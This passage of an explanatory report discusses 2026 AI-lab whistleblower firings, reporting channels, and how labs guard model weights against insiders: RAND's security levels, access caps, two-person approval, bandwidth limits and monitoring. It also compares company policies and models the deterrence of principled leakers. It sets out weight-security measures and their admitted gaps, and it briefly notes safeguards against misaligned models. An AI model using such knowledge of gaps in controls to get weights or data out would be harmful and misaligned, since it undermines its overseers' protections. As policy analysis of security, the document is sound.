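The best-known dispute of 2026 began on 1 October, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety bodies, saying that communications about their dismissal had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

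Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluation group that the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

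OpenAI replied that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers shared something they shouldn't have. Both accounts could be partly true if the company enforced a real rule more strictly against people it found troublesome.

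Whoever is right, the case shows another gap in the law. Neither section 1833(b) nor SB 53 specifically covers a disclosure to METR, because it is not a government agency, a lawyer or a manager. Yet METR is an independent evaluator, the sort of expert that the Right to Warn signatories wanted staff to be able to reach. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, the companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

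An earlier case at OpenAI is even harder to judge. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has sued over his firing. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he repeatedly told supervisors the company was neglecting safety, and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. He warned that Grok might spread discrimination or weapons-related information, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* (2026). These claims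 come from his complaint, and a court would still have to weigh them against xAI's account.

Timing alone can't establish whether a punishment was retaliation in cases like these. People who criticise their employer also miss deadlines and break rules, and a company that wants to remove a critic can usually find a fault to cite. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Under SB 53, a covered employee has to show only that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

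In September 2026, Jacob Coxon avoided the problem by resigning from Anthropic before speaking out. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon needed no secret documents to give his opinion of the companies. Iris could do the same, but her complaint is about one test, and without the report her company could deny it.

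### Do good channels prevent leaks?

No study has measured whether AI companies with better channels have fewer leaks, and with so few known leaks it would be difficult to do. The evidence from elsewhere is suggestive. In a 2011 survey of American workers by the Ethics Resource Center, a research nonprofit, 18 percent of those who reported misconduct at work ever told someone outside the company. Of those, 84 percent had tried inside first. For every 100 people who reported something, that makes

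100 × 0.18 × 0.84 ≈ 15

who went outside after trying inside, and about 3 who went straight outside. If companies had satisfied all 15, outside reports would have fallen by more than four-fifths. That is the most a perfect channel could have achieved, and real ones would do worse, since some complaints are about things the company has no intention of changing. Most outside reports are also not leaks.

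Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal hotlines at American public companies. Companies where staff use of the hotline was one standard deviation higher had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. Hotlines may let managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may have both fewer problems and employees who trust the hotline. The study also measured lawsuits rather than leaks.

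Aviation shows why it matters who receives the reports. In 1975 the US aviation regulator invited pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes, but it soon recognised that they would hesitate to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removes the names. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. People have since filed more than two million reports. An AI equivalent would need a recipient able to understand a test result and with no power over the sender's career.

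The most direct evidence comes from the National Security Agency, where official channels failed Thomas Drake. He complained to his superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional investigators about a surveillance programme he considered wasteful and illegal before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors later charged him with crimes carrying up to 35 years in prison, though he ultimately pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Edward Snowden has said that there would have been no Edward Snowden without Thomas Drake. Snowden may have been justifying himself, but his account of how an employee decides that official routes are a trap is plausible.

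The Right to Warn signatories likewise accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, and claimed the freedom to go public only while it did not. A good channel should make people like them less likely to leak documents. It might also reduce the risk to weights indirectly, by resolving a complaint before it turns into contempt for the company. It would do little to deter someone like Hall, who wanted another power to have the weapon, or an engineer who believes every model should be free, because neither has a complaint that a compliance department could resolve.

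### Could protection go too far?

Most of the laws above protect confidential reports to a short list of recipients, which limits the damage if a report is mistaken. People disagree about whether the law should also protect disclosure to the public. AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the federal bill to do so if other reporting has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is "imminent and serious". This resembles the European rule, and it would protect Iris if she went public after the attorney general ignored her.

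Critics of broad protection have good reason to worry about the exception for imminent danger. Some AI researchers sincerely believe that the technology could kill everyone within a few years, and they might see almost any new model as an imminent and serious danger. They could publish confidential research after each release and claim protection. A court would consider whether their belief was reasonable, but only months after publication, and because experts in the field disagree so widely, it might accept many alarming beliefs as reasonable.

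An employee with a valid concern can still do harm by disclosing it carelessly. Suppose Iris sent a journalist the complete log of the nerve agent test to prove her point. The log would include the model's instructions for making the nerve agent, and a newspaper's email system isn't secure enough to hold them. A rule like the European one would encourage her to send only the test report instead of the log.

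Employers also fear that someone about to lose their job will file a report to make dismissal harder. That will sometimes happen, and a strict burden of proof makes it a bigger problem for the company. Legal protection could also weaken security. If OpenAI's account of the October firings is correct, a law protecting all communication with outside evaluators would have made it harder to enforce rules on sensitive information, and similar rules help protect the weights. But if the researchers' account is correct, the company was able to punish people for doing their jobs because there was no such law. A law could reduce both risks by naming approved evaluators in advance and protecting what staff tell them in confidence, provided that no one sends them weights or material the evaluation doesn't need.

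## How do AI companies stop insiders from copying weights?

AI companies protect weights from their own staff by giving few people access, requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions, limiting how fast data can leave the company, and monitoring those who have access. These measures can stop most employees from copying a model. They are less reliable against a skilled engineer whose job is to run the systems that hold the weights, and Anthropic has said that its current security standard doesn't cover such engineers.

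### RAND's five security levels

Most public discussion of weight security uses the scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These fall into nine categories, including software flaws, stolen passwords, break-ins, compromised suppliers and the recruitment of employees. The experts then judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each describes what a company would need to stop the matching class of attacker, and includes every measure from the levels below it.

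| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures against insiders that enter at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff; a record of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | No weights on laptops; a log that nobody can edit; a search for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of weights outside an isolated room; caps on access; approval by two people; background checks; an insider-threat programme |
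| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Encryption while the model runs; limits on outbound data built into hardware; a day's wait before changes to code that handles weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network or in sealed hardware; nobody works with the system alone |

RAND designed SL2 to stop outsiders. Some of its measures would also hinder an insider, but RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates at SL3 because stopping either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. An engineer who acts alone out of conviction falls under SL3. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service is harder to stop, because the service can add its own hackers and equipment to the engineer's access.

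RAND offered the levels as a rough guide, not a pass-or-fail standard. Its 32 experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Only two of the experts specialised in insider threats, but the group agreed that insiders were a significant risk. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5.

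### Fewer people, fewer copies and a second approval

The simplest defence is to reduce the number of people who could take the weights. At SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with strict limits on the output. At most 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy them. Some of the experts wanted a limit in the low tens and said the weights couldn't be secure without it. Others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or impractical.

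Companies also need to limit the number of copies, because a thief needs only the least protected one. A developer may keep separate copies for training, research and serving customers, and researchers may make more for convenience. At SL2 the company searches its network for unauthorized copies. At SL3 it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make their own copies.

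Two-person approval prevents anyone from completing a sensitive action alone. If an engineer wants to change the code that controls access to the weights, a colleague has to review and accept the change. At SL3, copying the full weights, for instance to set up a new data centre, needs several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the head of security. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass approval by forcing a change through or opening the files directly with other tools.

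Nevo's earlier example, in which a chief executive is 98 percent sure of each employee, can show how much these two defences might achieve together. With 50 people who can each act alone, the chance that at least one is willing to steal is about 64 percent. If a theft takes two willing people, the chance that the company employs at least two is

1 − 0.98^50 − (50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49) ≈ 0.26, or 26 percent.

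| People with access | Chance of a theft if one can act alone | Chance if two must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |

As with Nevo's original figure, the true chances are surely much lower. The table assumes that two willing thieves would always find each other, which overstates the danger, and that employees' intentions are independent, which understates it. People who act on principle often have friends who share their beliefs, as Theodore Hall did in Saville Sax, so independence is a poor assumption for them. A company can partly reduce this risk by choosing the approver from another team. An approver who accepts every request without reading it adds no protection.

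### Keeping the weights where they are

Most people who work with a model don't need to see its weights. At SL3 they use an interface, a program that passes their requests to the model and returns only certain kinds of result. A customer sends text and gets text back. A researcher doing further training sends examples and corrections, and the weights change on the server without being sent to the researcher. Security staff have to check that nobody could misuse the interface to reconstruct the model, which is harder than checking that users can't download the weights directly.

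Encryption scrambles a stored file so that only someone with the key can read it. But a chip can't multiply scrambled weights in the ordinary way, so it has to unscramble them before running the model, and an administrator who controls the machine might then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. The chip creates the key inside a protected area, and the key never leaves. Only code that reviewers have already approved can run in this area, and that code unscrambles the weights, computes the answer and releases only the answer. An administrator looking at the machine's memory from outside the area would see only scrambled data.

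RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in 2024 the versions available for AI chips didn't protect against someone tampering with the hardware. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* ranked the technology fourth among the most important areas for work, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The technology also means a company has to trust the people who approve the code instead of its administrators, so a second person needs to approve the code too.

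A limit on outbound data uses the size of the model against the thief. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. On a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, sending it takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

If the company limits the connection to ten megabits per second, it takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

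A two-hour transfer could finish in an evening, before anyone looked at an alert. A nine-day transfer gives the security team a working week to notice the unusual traffic and cut it off, but only if someone is monitoring for it.

RAND's suggestions are much stricter. One option at SL3 is to limit each approved researcher to one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to copy a terabyte. RAND advised companies to assume that a usable copy might be a tenth of the full size or smaller, because compressed models can still work well. Copying a tenth of a terabyte would still take more than eight years.

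Such limits are harder to apply to the servers that answer customers. For SL4, RAND suggested that the data leaving a protected installation in a year should not exceed about 5 percent of the size of the weights, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. If 100 million people a day each received a thousand-token answer, which is about 4 kilobytes of text, the answers alone would total 400 gigabytes a day. A single installation would reach its yearly limit in three hours, so the company would have to divide the work among nearly 3,000 installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. A large operator may have that many groups of servers, but the example helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some said it was incredibly useful and barely hindered legitimate work, while others called it ineffective and harmful.

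A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from copying weights to a drive and carrying it out. At higher security levels, companies therefore disable the ports on machines that hold weights, ban phones and storage devices nearby, and search the premises for hidden equipment, such as the recording device that OpenAI's staff found in a conference room.

### Monitoring and vetting staff

Even a well-designed system needs a few people with broad powers to maintain it, so companies also monitor and vet their staff. Logging starts at SL1 with a record of who opened the weights and when. From SL2, the log must be impossible to edit, since an administrator could otherwise erase the evidence. At SL3, software flags unusual behaviour, such as someone suddenly moving more data, and security staff review samples by hand. Companies can also plant fake weights that no employee has a reason to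 open, so that any access raises an alarm, though many of RAND's experts doubted that this works.

Logs are more useful the sooner someone reviews them. xAI says it discovered Xuechen Li's alleged copying in a routine review 17 days after it happened. That was soon enough to get a court order against one man with a new job to lose, but if he had published weights, strangers would have had more than two weeks to download them.

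RAND recommends background checks for all employees at SL3, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. At SL4 it adds occasional integrity tests and a scheme like the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible. Company checks can find a criminal record or a false qualification, but they are unlikely to uncover a secret relationship with a foreign intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* therefore proposes that governments and developers create vetting adapted to jobs with access to sensitive AI capabilities.

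Vetting is a weak defence against someone with no criminal past who forms a moral objection after joining. The insider-threat programme that RAND includes at SL3 is meant to catch such changes. It trains staff to recognise worrying behaviour, gives them a way to report it, and warns them that the company will prosecute theft. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest, so most cases had no recorded warning. Shaw and Sellers's critical-path research suggests that the company's response matters as much as a colleague's report, because a clumsy response can worsen the employee's grievance.

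### What Anthropic promises

In an early statement, *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic said it was introducing approval by two people. In October 2024 it published plans for a security standard, ASL-3, for models that could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons. According to Anthropic (2026), the plans would end standing access to the weights. Engineers would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security key and get a colleague's approval. They would then receive temporary access with as few permissions as possible. The plans also included tools that let researchers work without accessing the weights, and fake weights as a trap.

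Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes approval by two people, limits on outbound bandwidth, and controls on what software employees' computers can run.

Just before this, on 14 May, Anthropic had changed whom the standard was supposed to stop. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working with a foreign government. The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it mattered for principled insiders. The company now promised to stop only "basic" insiders, which clearly left out an engineer who has access to the weight systems and acts alone.

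Narrowing a promise days before it is due looks bad and weakens the case for voluntary commitments in general. In Anthropic's favour, the company published the change, and an honest exclusion is better than a promise it couldn't keep. The promise also still covered employees without access to the weight systems, who are the majority.

People then disagreed about who counts as an insider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* began an argument over the cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and critics said that executives and engineers at those companies could probably access the weights. An Anthropic employee replied that the May change had put this threat out of scope. Critics answered that "insider" plainly meant Anthropic's employees and perhaps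 its contractors. One estimated that the wider reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threats the policy covered, when most readers would have guessed 50 to 100.

Both sides had a point. Someone who controls the machine that holds the weights is as dangerous as an employee, so it makes sense to define insiders by access rather than employment. But a reader who sees "corporate espionage teams" on the list of threats the company will stop would not expect an unstated exception for cloud providers, which are some of the largest corporations in the industry. The company could have prevented the dispute by adding a sentence that named them.

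Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but these insiders are still excluded. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's February 2026 risk report, which says that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3" because stopping them would take more investment in security than the company had achieved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also recommends a far higher goal for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research: even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone.

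The company's own plans are more modest. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for threats, including "concerning behavior by insiders". By July 2027 it aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements, which since October has included physical security at data centres. These are public goals, not binding commitments, but the dates at least let outsiders see when the company misses them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that the new policy requires the company to make a good argument for safety and then lets the company decide whether the argument is good. The complaint is fair for decisions inside the company, although the policy does require outside review of some risk reports.

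### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

According to a passage that Delaney and colleagues quote, OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards that can withstand attackers inside and outside the company, as well as misaligned models. This is broader than Anthropic's promise but much less specific, since it doesn't say how much access the internal attacker might have. In June 2024 OpenAI said that access to sensitive research weights needed several people's approval and that its research network could send data only to approved destinations.

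Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's security levels. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, recommends security in line with SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND left insiders out of SL2, so the framework may not recommend any protection designed to stop an employee, even for a model that could help with a biological weapon. Google may well protect such models better than its framework recommends, because it has run large data centres for decades and defends them against state hackers.

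| Developer | What its published policy says about insiders | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Robust controls against insiders who have no access to weight systems | Excludes those who have it |
| OpenAI | Safeguards should withstand internal and external attackers | Doesn't say how much access the attacker has |
| Google DeepMind | Uses RAND's levels, which cover insiders from SL3 | Recommends only SL2 at some dangerous thresholds |

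The table compares what the companies have written, so the company that most clearly admits a gap doesn't necessarily have the weakest security.

### Telling regulators in confidence

A company can't publish everything about its insider defences without helping the people it wants to stop, but if it publishes nothing, outsiders have to take its word. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers describe these defences to regulators in a confidential annex to the risk reports that they already have to write. The annex would cover three things:

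- what a malicious insider could do with the company's internal models that they couldn't do with public ones;
- how the company vets staff, how many people it has flagged, and which security rules they have broken;
- how many people can use, retrain or copy each model, and what would stop or detect them.

The counts would include retired models that are still highly capable, and versions that researchers use for testing, which lack the usual safety training. Regulators could then compare companies. If 40 people could copy the weights at one developer and 400 could at another, the second would have to explain why.

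The rules behind such reports vary in strictness. Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws in California and New York require developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use and to follow their own plans, but set no minimum standard. A company could therefore report weak defences and still comply. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring its signatories, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to protect against insider threats.

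Confidential reports also have drawbacks. A regulator needs staff who can judge whether a defence works or is only described well, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. A collection of every developer's weaknesses would be worth stealing, so regulators would have to guard it about as carefully as the companies guard their weights. A company that expects criticism for a high number of rule violations may record fewer of them. Having outside specialists try to copy a harmless test file with an ordinary engineer's permissions would produce better evidence than the company's own statistics, and the proposal includes tests of this kind.

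### Why training methods are harder to guard

All of these defences work better for weights than for the training methods that produced them. A company can keep weights on a few servers and monitor what leaves them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that training methods are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of many employees, and can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. They count 44 ways to obtain these methods. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit human weaknesses, such as employees' tendency to say too much at a conference or a party.

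Limits on outbound data don't stop insiders from leaking training methods. A ten-kilobyte note explaining a new method would cross the ten-megabit connection in less than a hundredth of a second, compared with nine days for the weights, and someone who remembers the method doesn't need the connection at all. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned a year's worth of them could do the same work with roughly a third of the computing power.

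The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person knows only the part of the work they need. One team might know how the company selects its training data and another how it rewards the model's answers, but few people would know both. At the higher security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe sealed workspaces, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They expect this to disrupt work more than protecting weights does, because it limits what colleagues can say to each other every day.

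Compartmentalisation can also hide wrongdoing. If the team that tests a model never learns what the sales team has told customers, nobody may be able to notice that those claims don't match the test results. A company that divides its staff this way therefore needs someone independent with access to every team's work, such as an auditor or a safety committee.

### What strong security costs

The most obvious drawback of these controls is that they slow research. Researchers who have to wait for approvals, book an isolated room or work through a restricted interface will try fewer ideas. Some safety work would slow down too. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research requires full access to the weights, which would break its SL3 rules, but says better interfaces can recover much of the lost productivity.

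Nobody has published a good estimate of how much isolated networks reduce productivity, but Anthropic has started to measure it. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks would be practical within one or two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist. By October, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it had built prototype isolated environments and run real workloads in them to test the effect on productivity. It gave no figure, but said it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. That suggests the loss is acceptable for serving a finished model, which is more routine than research.

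Vetting can turn into suspicion of foreigners. Frontier developers employ many people born in China, India, Iran and elsewhere, and a manager who fears espionage may find it easiest to keep them away from sensitive work. The risk of espionage is real, since RAND cites reports of the Chinese government threatening people abroad. But screening by nationality would have missed the best-known principled leakers, Ellsberg, Manning and Snowden, who were all Americans. A company that screened this way would also lose talented staff and give those who stayed a reason to resent it. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics accused it of bias against people with ties to China.

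A better response is to help employees who come under pressure. Delaney and colleagues ask whether companies have a confidential channel for staff who think someone is targeting them. An engineer whose parents have been threatened is much more likely to use that channel if it won't end their career. Limiting access has another advantage over screening by background, because the limits apply equally to everyone.

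Monitoring can breed resentment too, and it produces many false alarms. If a company with 5,000 employees uses AI to search its records, and the system wrongly flags one employee in a thousand each working day, that makes five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 a year. If investigators treat each flagged employee as a suspect, the programme may anger more people than it catches stealing.

Monitoring can also silence critics. Iris, the engineer with the suppressed nerve agent result, would have to open the test report and save a copy before she could show it to California's attorney general. That could look just like theft to a monitoring system. If her manager received the alert, the company would know about her complaint before the attorney general did. Anthropic plans to search for "concerning behavior by insiders," so somebody has to decide whether behavior like hers is concerning.

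Companies can reduce the problem by monitoring access to weights much more closely than access to documents, and by not sending alerts about employees to their managers. Weights are so much larger than test reports that a company can block the export of a terabyte without reading anybody's messages. Under its policy, Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, lets people choose who receives them and promises not to retaliate. Those promises cover reports that Anthropic has broken its own policy, so they would be more convincing if an outside body could check how investigators use the monitoring data.

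The most surprising objection is that good security could make AI more dangerous by speeding up the race to build it:

1. Companies invest more in a model when rivals can't steal it.
2. Strong security makes theft harder.
3. Strong security therefore increases investment in frontier models.
4. More investment brings dangerous models sooner, with less time to make them safe.

The reasoning resembles the usual case for patents, and the direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is doubtful. If fear of theft strongly discouraged investment, we would not expect developers to have committed hundreds of billions of dollars while admitting that their security has large gaps.

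Weak security also speeds up a race, since a lagging rival can steal the best model and continue from there. This makes it harder for the leader to slow down safely. Anthropic's policy says that if the company is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risks are under control. A six-month delay would do little to reduce those risks if a competitor could steal the model in the first week and keep developing it without the same caution.

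People who worry about concentrated power also object that a company protected from its own employees is protected from being exposed or stopped by them. Securing weights needn't have that effect, because employees expose misconduct through documents and testimony. The greater risk comes from the few people who still control the model after everyone else has lost access. Requiring two people's approval gives little protection if the chief executive can dismiss the second person. Anthropic recommends that controls bind even the chief executive, but a company can't easily enforce such a rule against the person who runs it, so someone outside the chief executive's control would have to approve any exception.

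## Do these deterrents work on someone who acts on principle?

The threat of prison or of losing company shares probably deters a principled insider less than an ordinary thief, because someone who acts on principle already expects to suffer for it. Controls that make a model hard to copy work against both. The evidence comes mainly from studies of street crime, protest and war, and nobody has published a test of these claims on AI engineers.

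### An economic model of the decision

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits like everyone else. In this model, a person commits an offence if they expect to get more out of it than out of anything else they could do with the same time and resources. If the alternative is to carry on as before, and we ignore how people feel about risk, they offend when

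gain > chance of punishment × cost of punishment.

Becker counts the income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", so the gain can include the satisfaction of doing what seems right. For a principled insider it helps to separate the parts. The moral benefit depends on whether the act achieves its aim, and the insider may also feel that betraying colleagues or endangering strangers is wrong. The condition then becomes

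*G* + *q* × *M* > *p* × *C* + *H*,

where *G* is the personal gain, *M* is how much the insider values the moral aim, *q* is the chance of achieving it, *p* is the chance of punishment, *C* is the cost of that punishment, and *H* is the moral cost of the betrayal and any harm that follows.

Take two imaginary engineers. Leo wants to sell his company's model for $10 million. Ruth wants to publish hers, because she thinks the company is abusing its sole control of it. Both face a 50 percent chance of a punishment that they would each pay $12 million to avoid. Leo has no moral aim and few scruples, so his *H* is $1 million. Ruth would give $100 million, if she had it, to end the abuse. She thinks publishing has a 40 percent chance of doing that, and her *H* is $10 million. All these numbers are invented. In millions of dollars,

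Leo: 10 > 0.5 × 12 + 1 = 7, so he steals the model.

Ruth: 0.4 × 100 = 40 > 0.5 × 12 + 10 = 16, so she publishes it.

The table changes one thing at a time and compares the benefits with the costs.

| Change | Leo | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment costs twice as much | 10 against 13: gives up | 40 against 22: publishes |
| Chance of punishment rises to 90% | 10 against 11.8: gives up | 40 against 20.8: publishes |
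| Security leaves a 10% chance of getting the model out | 1 against 7: gives up | 4 against 16: gives up |
| Chance of achieving the moral aim falls to 10% | No effect: steals | 10 against 16: gives up |
| Moral cost of publishing rises to $40 million | No effect: steals | 40 against 46: gives up |
| A report to a regulator has a 30% chance of ending the abuse and costs $2 million | No effect: steals | Reports it instead |

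In the last row, Ruth chooses to report to the regulator, even though this is less likely to succeed than publishing. Reporting has a net value to her of 30 − 2 = 28, compared with 40 − 16 = 24 for publishing. A lawful route can therefore be preferable to a more effective crime if it requires little sacrifice and does no harm.

Punishment alone would deter Ruth only if she would pay more than $60 million to avoid it, five times the present cost. Even if every leaker were caught (*p* = 100 percent), the present punishment would not be enough, because her costs would be only $22 million.

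These results depend on how much Ruth values her aim. If she valued it at $45 million, she would still publish, by 18 to 16, but doubling the punishment would stop her. Penalties can deter people who are only half convinced. They also weigh more on engineers than on most offenders because, as Becker points out, prison costs more to people who could earn more outside it. Even a sentence as short as Linwei Ding's would cost a well-paid engineer a great deal.

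### Being caught deters more than a long sentence

Research on real offenders suggests that the certainty of being caught deters crime, while the severity of the punishment adds much less, as Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*. In the formula, by contrast, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity.

Some of the best evidence comes from sudden changes in the penalty. In Florida, offenders face much harsher courts from their 18th birthday, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun killings. But under California's "three strikes" law, people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious conviction had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people who did not, though the cost of imprisoning them probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast,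 an experiment with people who owed court fines found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail got many of them to pay.

Nagin infers that lengthening an already long sentence deters very little. If that holds for engineers, raising the maximum sentence for trade secret theft from 10 years to 20 would deter them less than convincing them that the company would notice a theft. Tyler (2024) also ranks the likelihood of punishment first, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, because a person facing prison might reasonably prefer to serve the sentence sooner.

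In Becker's model, certainty matters more than severity only if offenders enjoy taking risks. Nagin suggests instead that certainty matters more because an arrest itself harms offenders, for example by losing them the respect of friends and family, whatever the sentence. Nagin's explanation fits engineers better, since an arrest for theft could end a career before any trial.

An arrest may improve a principled insider's reputation, at least among people who share the cause. Ellsberg surrendered publicly, and Snowden revealed his name within days of the first articles. Better detection can't deter someone who plans to reveal their identity, though it could still deter someone like the LLaMA uploader, who stayed anonymous.

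Nagin also argues that police prevent far more crime by being visible beforehand than by catching people afterwards. After German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Copying a model is more like fraud, because it happens at a desk where no patrol would see it. A company therefore has to create its own visible deterrent, such as a colleague who must approve the copy.

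Another difference is that many street offenders are young and act on impulse, while an engineer would have to plan the theft of model weights. Planning leaves time to think about prison, so severity might matter somewhat more to engineers than Nagin's evidence suggests. Research on office workers is closer to their situation. *Seeing the forest and the trees*, which pools 25 studies of whether employees follow security rules, found that rewards and punishments were only weakly linked to compliance. Employees' attitudes, beliefs and sense of what is normal mattered more. But obeying a password policy is a much smaller decision than whether to steal a frontier model, and penalties may work better against deliberate misuse than against carelessness.

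### Values that people refuse to trade

The calculation for Ruth assumes that she can weigh her moral aim against other things she values. Some people refuse to make such trade-offs over what psychologists call sacred values, which need not be religious. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports a study of these values among 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. The study counted people as moral absolutists if they rejected any trade over a disputed issue, such as land or the refugees' right to return, however much their people would gain. About 46 percent of the settlers were absolutists about land.

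Each participant then considered a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful concession. Some saw only the concession. Others saw the same deal with a material benefit added, such as $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The rest saw a version where the other side gave up something sacred to it or made a symbolic gesture, such as an apology.

The material benefit reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as Becker's model would predict, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. Symbolic concessions, which added nothing of material value, had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the Palestinian students, for example, these concessions cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by nearly half.

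An AI company might make a similar mistake by offering a retention bonus to an engineer who has complained about a hidden test result. If the engineer thinks honesty about the danger should not be traded for money, the bonus will look like a bribe. The chief executive might do more good by admitting the company was wrong, provided the company also published the result. But Ginges and colleagues studied people in a long and violent conflict, measured reactions to hypothetical deals, and offered rewards rather than threatening penalties.

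*What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) extends the argument to threats. Atran argues that harsher consequences for violence are unlikely to dissuade "devoted actors", people who hold a sacred value and feel inseparable from a group that shares it. The examples include suicide bombers and Britain's refusal to negotiate with Germany in 1940. Atran acknowledges that Britain may have refused because nobody could trust Hitler to keep a deal. Similarly, an engineer might turn down a generous settlement because they distrust the company, so the refusal would not prove that money can't persuade them.

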